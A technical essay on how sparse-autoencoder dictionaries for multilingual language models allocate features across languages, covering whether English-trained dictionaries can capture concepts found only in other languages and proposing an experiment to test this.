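Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 were trained mainly on English, which limits what a multilingual dictionary can extract from them. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* studies a 3.35-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for more than 70 languages. A community team in the lab's open-science programme trained dictionaries of 16,384 features for the model's four versions, one general and three adapted to different regions. The dictionaries were trained on text balanced across 61 languages and explained about 95% of the variance in the activations at layer 28 of 36.

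The team sorted the features by the languages and scripts they fired on, using translations of about 1,000 sentences. In the general version, 76% fired broadly across languages and scripts, 6% fired mainly on one script, 1.4% fired mainly on one language, and the rest fitted none of these groups. The adapted versions had nearly the same proportions. Most features in a small dictionary therefore seem to represent what languages have in common, even when every language has an equal share of the training text.

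The 1.4% is 226 features, 93 of them for Irish. Forty of the 61 languages have at most one such feature. Irish stands out because an average Irish token activates about 645 features, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. Before the team corrected for this, Irish had 752 of the 941 features that seemed specific to one language. Similar counts from other dictionaries, including those in the fifteen-language study of Llama 3.2 1B, may need the same correction.

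It is unclear why Irish activates so many features. Splitting words into more tokens doesn't explain the overall pattern, because the languages whose words Tiny Aya splits most, such as Gujarati, activate the fewest features per token. The dictionary may use many weak features to rebuild Irish where a few strong ones would be enough for English. About 140 features fire on an average token, although the training target was 64, so some of the 76% may also be features that fire weakly on everything.

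These results can't show what multilingual training changed, because the team did not train an English-only dictionary for comparison. The test sentences are also translations of the same text, so they contain few concepts specific to one language. The training text left out six African languages, including Hausa and Zulu, and the team writes that the dictionaries can't represent them. That claim is probably too strong, because many features are shared across languages, but nobody has measured how well the dictionaries work on those six.

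The team also tested whether features for Thai can reveal bad answers in Thai. When asked about Ayutthaya, the former Thai capital, the model described an Indian television actress in fluent Thai. Across 30 answers, the activity of the Thai features had almost no correlation with quality (0.05), though a sample this small could miss a moderate effect. Their activity did drop when the model stopped writing Thai. A dictionary may therefore identify a language well without showing that an answer in that language is false.

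### The cost of sharing a fixed number of features

Each feature a dictionary uses for Thai leaves one fewer for everything else. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept gets its own feature depends closely on how often it occurs in the training text. A concept had about an even chance of getting one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts.

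For a dictionary of 32,768 features, this rule gives a threshold of roughly one occurrence in 33,000 tokens. Suppose a concept from American tax law occurs once in every 20,000 tokens of English text and never in other languages. An English-trained dictionary would probably have a feature for it. In an equal mix of 21 languages, the concept would occur once in 420,000 tokens, and the dictionary would need about 13 times as many features to include it. The rule comes from much larger dictionaries, so it may not hold exactly for small ones.

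A concept that occurs in every language isn't diluted in this way, provided that the model represents it in the same direction everywhere. If the directions differ, the dictionary may split the concept into several copies. Suppose that a model's directions for a concept in French and Thai have a cosine of 0.8, about what Schut and colleagues found for topics across languages. A single feature halfway between the two directions misses

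(1 − 0.8) / 2 = 10%

of the squared length of each. A second copy of the feature would remove this error. The dictionary could instead use the extra feature for a rare concept that it now misses completely. If both concepts are equally strong when they occur, the copy reduces the loss more whenever the common concept is over ten times as frequent as the rare one. Training can therefore favour a duplicate of something already covered over a feature for something new.

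The dictionary doesn't need a separate copy of each concept for each language if French differs from Thai in the same way for every concept, because one feature per language can account for the difference. The high proportion of broad features in Tiny Aya suggests that concepts are more often shared across languages than copied for each one, at least in a dictionary of that size.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, under certain assumptions, a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common features in its training text, and a larger one adds rarer features while keeping the common ones. In their tests on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. The rest evidently depended on the text, the random starting point or both.

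A larger dictionary is therefore one way to add languages without giving up much English. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger size they tested, up to 131,072. Some broad features that had split into narrower ones at medium sizes came back at larger sizes. But larger dictionaries also need more varied text, and repeating the same text can't make up for a lack of variety. Koriagin and colleagues found that doubling the number of features roughly doubled the number of different activations needed before reconstruction levelled off.

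### Evidence from web text and chat

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the link between frequency and features came from the dictionaries' training text or the model's, because the two closely resembled each other. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, kept the model the same and changed only the dictionary's text. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each for a small Qwen chat model, one on 400 million tokens of mostly web text and the other on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations.

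The researchers then looked for a concept that matters in such conversations but is rare on the web. The web dictionary needed more than 32 features to describe the concept as well as one feature from the chat dictionary did. The web dictionary's closest single feature represented a broader idea. A similar miss in another language, as in the hanami example, would be hard to notice. The text used to train the dictionary also mattered more than whether the activations came from the chat model or from the version before chat training.

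The chat dictionary explained more of the variance than the web dictionary on conversations (81% versus 75%), but less on web text (74% versus 81%). Replacing English training text with Thai might similarly make a dictionary worse on English, though mixing the two should do less harm. This evidence comes from one small model and one dictionary per kind of text, and web pages and chats differ in ways that languages don't.

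Continuing to train an existing dictionary on new text takes less compute than starting again. McDougall and colleagues adapted the dictionaries for the original Gemma 3 models to the chat versions by training them further on the chat models' answers to real users' prompts. The same method could adapt an English-trained dictionary to Thai. But the number of features would stay the same, so the developers would need to check which English features had changed or disappeared.

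## Can an English-trained dictionary capture a concept that appears only in other languages?

An English-trained dictionary can capture such a concept if English text activates the directions that the model uses for it. Nothing in training would lead the dictionary to learn a direction that English text never activates, whether the model's concept space leans toward English or is neutral between languages. Direct evidence is scarce because researchers have rarely tested dictionaries on concepts chosen for their absence from English text.

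### How the model might represent the concept

Many concepts that seem to belong to one language also appear in English text. For example, English encyclopedias cover King Sejong and the Hangul alphabet. If Korean and English mentions of a concept activate the same direction, an English-trained dictionary can have a feature for that direction. The feature may still be missing if the concept is rare in English, or it may fire too weakly on Korean text to pass its activation threshold.

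The model may instead build the concept out of others. It could represent hanami as a sum of directions for cherry blossom, picnics, spring and Japan, all of which English text activates. The dictionary could then rebuild the activation almost perfectly, but an auditor who used those features to find every mention of hanami would also find passages about tourists eating lunch in a Tokyo park.

Or the model may represent the concept with its own direction, which only text in other languages activates. This is most likely when the concept matters for predicting the next word and other concepts can't substitute for it.

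How well an English-trained dictionary covers a Korean concept depends partly on whether the model's internal space is language-neutral or English-biased. In a language-neutral space, Korean and English mentions of a concept share a direction, so features learned from English carry over. In an English-biased space, a Korean concept is likely to lie close to some English one, so English features can reconstruct much of it. In either case, the dictionary can't learn a feature for a direction that its training text never activates. Even in a neutral space, where an English sentence about the concept would activate the direction, the training text may not contain such a sentence.

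Concepts with directions of their own would be more common if models processed languages separately. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that small models separate languages more than they need to. They created up to eight copies of a model's vocabulary and wrote the same kind of English text in each, so the copies acted like languages with identical grammar and meaning but no words in common. With eight copies, a model of 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a particular level of accuracy as a model with a single vocabulary. The penalty disappeared when matching words in all the copies started training with identical vectors, which shows that the models could share what they learned across copies, though ordinary training didn't lead them to do so.

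Real languages share names, numerals and punctuation, which help a model connect them. When Howe and Wingate trained small models on real languages, they found partial sharing between languages overall but almost none early in training. Their largest models had about a billion parameters, and evidence from larger models points to much more sharing. A small model is therefore more likely to have Korean directions that English text never activates, even for concepts that English has, so an English-trained dictionary is more likely to miss them.

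### When the model has already lost the concept

An English pivot would cause a different kind of loss, in the model rather than in the dictionary. If the model converts hanami to "picnic" and keeps nothing else, its activations no longer contain the difference between the two, so no dictionary can recover it, whatever text the dictionary was trained on.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) argues that models retrieve facts through English-centred mechanisms and then translate them. It describes two ways this can fail. The model may never form the right English answer, or it may form that answer and then mistranslate it. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened, but in the second case the right answer is still present in the middle layers, where a dictionary could find it. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) instead describes the middle layers as a concept space largely independent of the input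 language, but it also traces many errors to the late switch into the target language.

Sometimes the model never learned the relevant facts. *NaijaFacts* (2026) asked models about Nigeria in Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa, and had them answer either in the same language or in English. Answering in English changed each model's average accuracy by no more than two points, and the paper concludes that the models lack the facts. But the comparison shows only that writing the answer in the question's language isn't the obstacle. A model could know a fact but fail to retrieve it when asked in Hausa.

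The same study suggests that this does happen, at least in weaker models. On questions about Britain and the United States, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 28 to 32 points when the question was in a Nigerian language instead of English. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 ranged from a loss of six points to a gain of three. An auditor who finds no feature for a Nigerian custom in one of these models should first check whether the model has learned about the custom at all.

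### When does a concept earn a feature?

Suppose the model does know the concept and gives it a direction of its own. Whether a dictionary learns a feature for it depends on how much the feature would reduce the training loss. Take a concept that appears in an activation with strength a, at right angles to everything else there, and assume that every feature direction has length 1. Without a feature for the concept, the reconstruction misses it, which adds a² to the loss. With a feature whose value is f, the concept adds

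(a − f)² + λf

where λ is the penalty on active features. The best value is f = a − λ/2, provided that a is larger than λ/2. The concept then adds λa − λ²/4 to the loss, so each use of the feature saves

a² − λa + λ²/4 = (a − λ/2)²

If a is smaller than λ/2, the best value is zero and the feature does not reduce the loss, however often the concept occurs. The penalty also makes the dictionary underestimate the strength of every concept it represents by λ/2. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) discusses this shrinkage, which earlier researchers had observed. It proposes specialised dictionaries because ordinary ones represent rare concepts poorly.

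A dictionary has a limited number of features, so concepts compete for them. If a concept occurs on a share p of the training tokens, a feature for it is worth

p · (a − λ/2)²

and the lowest loss comes from giving features to the concepts with the highest values. Strength matters as well as frequency. With λ = 2, a concept of strength 5 saves 16 per use and one of strength 2 saves only 1, so the stronger concept can be up to 16 times rarer and still come out ahead. Other dictionary designs change the saving but not the role of frequency. In a TopK dictionary, a feature saves a² whenever it is among the K largest, and in a JumpReLU dictionary it saves a² − λ.

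This ranking is idealised, because real concepts are not all at right angles to each other and training doesn't always find the best set of features. But frequency does matter in practice. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested dictionaries for image models on photographs of birds and found no feature for purple underparts. The paper attributes this to the small number of birds that had them.

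Now consider a concept that occurs once per million Korean tokens and once per billion English tokens. In 250 million tokens, the amount that Brinkmann and colleagues used for each dictionary, the concept would occur about this often:

| Training text | Expected occurrences | Tokens per occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| All English | 0.25 | 1 billion |
| 95% English, 5% Korean | 12.7 | About 20 million |
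| All Korean | 250 | 1 million |

An all-English sample has about a 78% chance of not containing the concept at all. Making 5% of the text Korean raises the expected number of occurrences about fiftyfold, but that is probably still far too few. With that mix, by the rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues, the dictionary would need roughly 20 million features to have an even chance of including one for a concept this rare. Even with all-Korean text, it would need about a million. A modest share of Korean text should therefore help with what is common in Korean, such as its grammar, but hardly at all with concepts that are rare even in Korean.

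An English-biased space makes a dedicated feature less likely still. Suppose the concept's direction has a cosine c with a feature that the dictionary already has, such as one for picnics. That feature will fire on the concept and rebuild part of it, so a new feature saves only

a²(1 − c²) − λa(1 − c)

With a = 3 and λ = 2, a feature for a concept with no close neighbour lowers the training loss by 4 each time it is used. With a neighbour at a cosine of 0.8, it lowers the loss by about 2. The closer a Korean concept is to an English one, the better the dictionary reconstructs it, but the less a separate feature for it would lower the loss.

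### Why a 95% reconstruction can miss the concept

Good reconstruction scores don't rule out a miss of this kind. Take an activation made of three parts at right angles to each other: content that English text also has, with length 4, the language of the text, with length 2, and the new concept, with length 1. The squared lengths are 16, 4 and 1. A dictionary that rebuilds the first two parts perfectly explains

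(16 + 4) / (16 + 4 + 1) = 20/21 ≈ 95%

of the squared length and contains nothing at all about the new concept. Its features would be identical for two texts that differ only in whether the concept is present.

The score in *Language Defaults Before Content* is stricter because it compares lengths instead of squared lengths. This reconstruction would score 0.78, well below the 0.90 to 0.96 measured for Gemma. But a score of 0.90 still leaves an error one-tenth as long as the activation, and that error could be a missing concept about half as strong as this one. Averaged over a whole text, missing a concept that is present on one token in a million lowers the share explained by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

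Having many features does not solve the problem, because only a few can be active on each token. The dictionaries that Andrylie and colleagues used have about 131,000 features per layer for activations with 2,048 dimensions. If all those features could be active at once, some combination of them would almost certainly rebuild any activation exactly, including one with a direction absent from the dictionary's training data. But only 32 can be active on each token, and the dictionary has to use those to represent the rest of the sentence.

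By a rough calculation, if the 131,000 features pointed in random directions, the one closest to a new concept's direction would capture only about 1% of its squared length. The best 32 together might capture a quarter, but none of the 32 would then be left to represent anything else. The encoder also scores features individually and keeps the highest-scoring ones, rather than searching for such combinations. Even if it found one, a reader couldn't tell from 32 unrelated features that the concept was there.

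### Words that English lacks

The best-known candidates for such concepts are "untranslatable" words. Dumas and colleagues showed that models can translate a concept averaged over several languages, but they name the German word "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature) as a case they did not study. They add that all the concepts they tested were very simple, and that more complex ones might behave differently.

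English text can convey a concept that English has no single word for, though. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) separates words for things that other cultures don't have from words with a rough translation that loses some detail. Chinese, for instance, has several words for "uncle", depending on how the person is related. English text often mentions mothers' younger brothers, so a model can build that concept from familiar parts. "Waldeinsamkeit" is also easy to explain in English, and people who write about untranslatable words often do so in English. Famous examples such as "Schadenfreude" are poor test cases because they appear often in English text.

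The closest evidence on how models represent such words comes from *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026), a study of emotion adjectives in models trained only on Korean and English. Nineteen of the Korean words had no single-word English equivalent, and 209 had exactly one. The researchers put each word into the sentence "I am X", recorded its vector, and measured its similarity to the nearest English emotion word. They repeated this for 4,000 combinations of model, layer, mathematical transformation and random sample.

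In 94% of these combinations, the untranslatable words tended to be less similar to their nearest English word than translatable words were to theirs. A classifier that combined the similarities flagged 18 of the 19 untranslatable words, but also a fair number of translatable ones. In the other direction, the same method flagged 26 of 27 English words that Korean lacks, so the result doesn't depend on English being the reference language.

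The models evidently don't treat every Korean emotion word as a copy of the nearest English one. This is only weak evidence against a strict English pivot, because Jung and colleagues took their vectors from the first layer and the last few layers, while a pivot would be in the middle layers, where researchers often apply dictionaries. The result also doesn't establish whether an untranslatable word has its own direction. A word the model builds from two or three English concepts would also be some distance from each of them, and the researchers compared each word only with single English words, not phrases. An easy next step would be to run a dictionary on the same 19 words and check what it fails to reconstruct.

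### Knowledge about other cultures

Research suggests that models can access much of their cultural knowledge through English. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", although most pumpkins in Japan are green. When the question mentioned Japan, it answered "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) call this the explicit–implicit localization gap in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. The model has the local knowledge but doesn't use it unless the prompt names the place.

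They measured the gap with questions that offered an American answer and a local one, such as which of two names is more common. They then tried to close it in Gemma 2 9B by steering. To find the steering direction, they subtracted activations for plain prompts from activations for prompts that began with a sentence like "I live in Turkey". They did this once with English prompts and once with prompts in the local language. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer.

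| Country | No steering | Direction from English prompts | Direction from local-language prompts | Prompt names the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 55.1% | 77.6% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 91.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 65.6% | 77.7% | 88.3% |

For Russia and Turkey, a direction found entirely with English prompts worked about as well as one found with local prompts. An English-trained dictionary has a reasonable chance of representing such a direction, since where people live often comes up in English text. For Bangladesh, the direction from English prompts helped much less. Part of the model's representation of a Bangladeshi setting may be active only on Bengali text, but one country is weak evidence for this. The test also can't detect knowledge that is entirely absent from English text, because the researchers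 wrote or collected questions that make sense in English.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that fire mostly on text from one culture. They collected 85 million tokens of text from six cultures, including proverbs, poetry, memes and survey answers about values. They also looked separately for neurons that fire mostly on one language's Wikipedia. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not also language neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off only these neurons for one culture harmed the model's performance on that culture's text about three-quarters as much as switching off all its culture neurons, and had little effect on performance on text from the other cultures.

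If these neurons respond to culture, models have components for Persian or Danish culture that are partly separate from those for the language. But the neurons may instead respond to a type of text, since a neuron that fires on Persian poetry but not on Persian encyclopedia articles would pass the test. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) used a different method and found culture neurons in different layers. It suggests that the ones Namazifard and Galke found mainly respond to typical token patterns. Neither study establishes whether English text about Iran activates the Persian culture neurons, which is the important question for an English-trained dictionary.

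### Names, events and slang

Local names and events are more likely than untranslatable words to appear only in other languages. English can describe a minor Korean television star, but English text rarely does. Slang is harder to detect because it often gives an existing word a new meaning. Koreans call a frustrating plot "goguma", or sweet potato, and an English-trained dictionary might respond with a feature for root vegetables. An auditor would then see the wrong concept rather than notice that one is missing.

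Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, collected facts of this kind from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They wrote 384 questions from these articles and translated each into the other 11 languages. When Gemini 2.0 Pro could answer a question in its original language, it answered the translations correctly 65% of the time, compared with 40% for Gemma 2 9B. Later models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, still had significant gaps between languages on these questions, according to *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025).

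Researchers disagree about whether the failures mean that models store such facts separately for each language. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes "language-specific silos". In its main example, a model correctly states in Arabic that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia but fails to do so in English or Swahili. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps* attributes most errors to answers that vary more between attempts, as if the model had the fact but was less confident of it in the other language.

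Attempts to recover the missing answers support the second view for at least some facts. Goldman and colleagues found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash the fact's original language raised its success on translated questions from 62% to 70%. Adding the Wikipedia article's title raised it to 76%, though a title can give away part of the answer. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) had a model reason in other languages before answering, which raised its accuracy on the same questions from 38.4% to 50.6%.

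Concepts may be only partly shared between languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studied how to make models forget facts, and found that each fact seems to have a large part shared between languages and smaller parts specific to each one. Removing the shared part made the model forget the fact in every language, while removing a language's own part mainly affected that language. A dictionary that learned only the shared part would miss the language-specific parts, as in the 95% example. But the study looked at a model's weights, not its activations, so it doesn't show how much a dictionary would miss. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes whether facts are stored in shared or language-specific parameters as a largely unanswered question.

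What a dictionary can capture depends only partly on who is right. Suppose Gemini stores the fact about Tobias Meister in a fully language-neutral way and can name him in answer to an English question. A dictionary trained on English text that never mentions German dubbing actors would still be unlikely to learn a feature for him. If a model fails to name him in English, the dictionary may still rebuild most of the activation for him from features for actors, German film and Brad Pitt.

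Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, provide better evidence because they controlled what the model read. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, after removing selected facts from the Persian text. They then tested whether the model could give those facts in Persian, which it could do only from what it had learned in English. Of their 500 facts, 114 were about people and things from the Persian-speaking world.

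Most facts did not transfer under the strictest conditions, and the Persian-related ones hardly transferred at all. The subjects of the Persian-related facts were orders of magnitude rarer in the English text than those of the general facts. Facts about Persian-related subjects that were common in English transferred moderately well, so the main obstacle was probably rarity rather than anything special about Persian culture. An English-trained dictionary would face the same shortage, and it would be trained on far less text than the 187 billion English tokens used to train the model.

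### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would check whether the dictionary can represent concepts that the model has learned but that are certainly missing from the dictionary's English text. Goldman and colleagues' questions could supply names and events, and the Korean emotion words could form a separate group. Researchers would first check that the model can explain each concept or answer questions about it in the original language.

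Next, they would remove the concepts from the English text. Oji and colleagues found that when they removed only the sentences that stated a fact, the model could still learn it from traces in the remaining text, so they also tried removing every sentence that mentioned the fact's subject. For a dictionary, it would be safest to remove every document that mentions the concept under any spelling or explains it without naming it.

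The researchers would then train dictionaries with the same number of tokens and features, as Al Ghussin and colleagues did for 21 languages. One would use only the filtered English text, and another would mix in Korean text that includes the concepts. A third would include Korean text without them, to show whether any gain comes from the concepts or just from more Korean. The researchers would train each dictionary several times from different random starting points.

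Finally, they would train a probe on the raw activations to tell texts about the concept from very similar texts without it, and look for the single feature that does this best. For hanami, the similar texts might describe other picnics in Japanese parks. The same probe on the reconstruction error would show whether the dictionary had left the concept out. The possible results are easy to tell apart:

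| How the model represents the concept | Probe on raw activations | Best feature in the English-trained dictionary | Probe on the reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same direction as a concept that remains in the English text | Works | Works | Adds little |
| As a combination of concepts found in English text | Works | Also fires on similar texts, but several features together work | Adds little |
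| In a direction of its own | Works | Fails | Works |
| As an English approximation | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Comparing the best feature with the probe isn't enough by itself. Heindrich and colleagues found that probes on the residual stream beat dictionary features even on the kind of text for which both were chosen, so some gap would appear for any concept. The researchers should therefore include ordinary concepts that both the English and the Korean text contain, and compute

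(S_mixed − S_English) for absent concepts − (S_mixed − S_English) for ordinary concepts

where S is the score of the best feature in each dictionary. A clearly positive result would mean that the missing text, and not some general difference between the dictionaries, had cost the English-trained dictionary its coverage.

The best feature can also score well by chance, because there are so many to choose from. In the study of bird photographs, even an untrained dictionary matched the labelled concepts better as it grew from 128 to 4,096 features. The researchers should choose the feature on one set of texts, score it on another, and also report the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size.

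The hardest part would be finding concepts common enough for the mixed dictionary to learn. With about 33,000 features and 250 million tokens, a concept would need to occur roughly 7,600 times to have an even chance of getting its own feature. If it appeared once per million tokens of Korean text, that would take 7.6 billion tokens. If the concept were too rare, both dictionaries would miss it, and the test couldn't show whether training only on English made a difference. To avoid this, the researchers could write many new and varied passages about each concept, or train a much larger dictionary on more text.

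Researchers could also invent a festival, teach it to the model only through Korean text, and include similar text in the mixed dictionary's training data. They would then know that no English text had mentioned the festival, and they could vary how often it occurs to see how frequent it must be before a feature appears. But the model may not represent a festival learned in a short period of training the way it represents a custom found in many contexts, so the test would also need real concepts.
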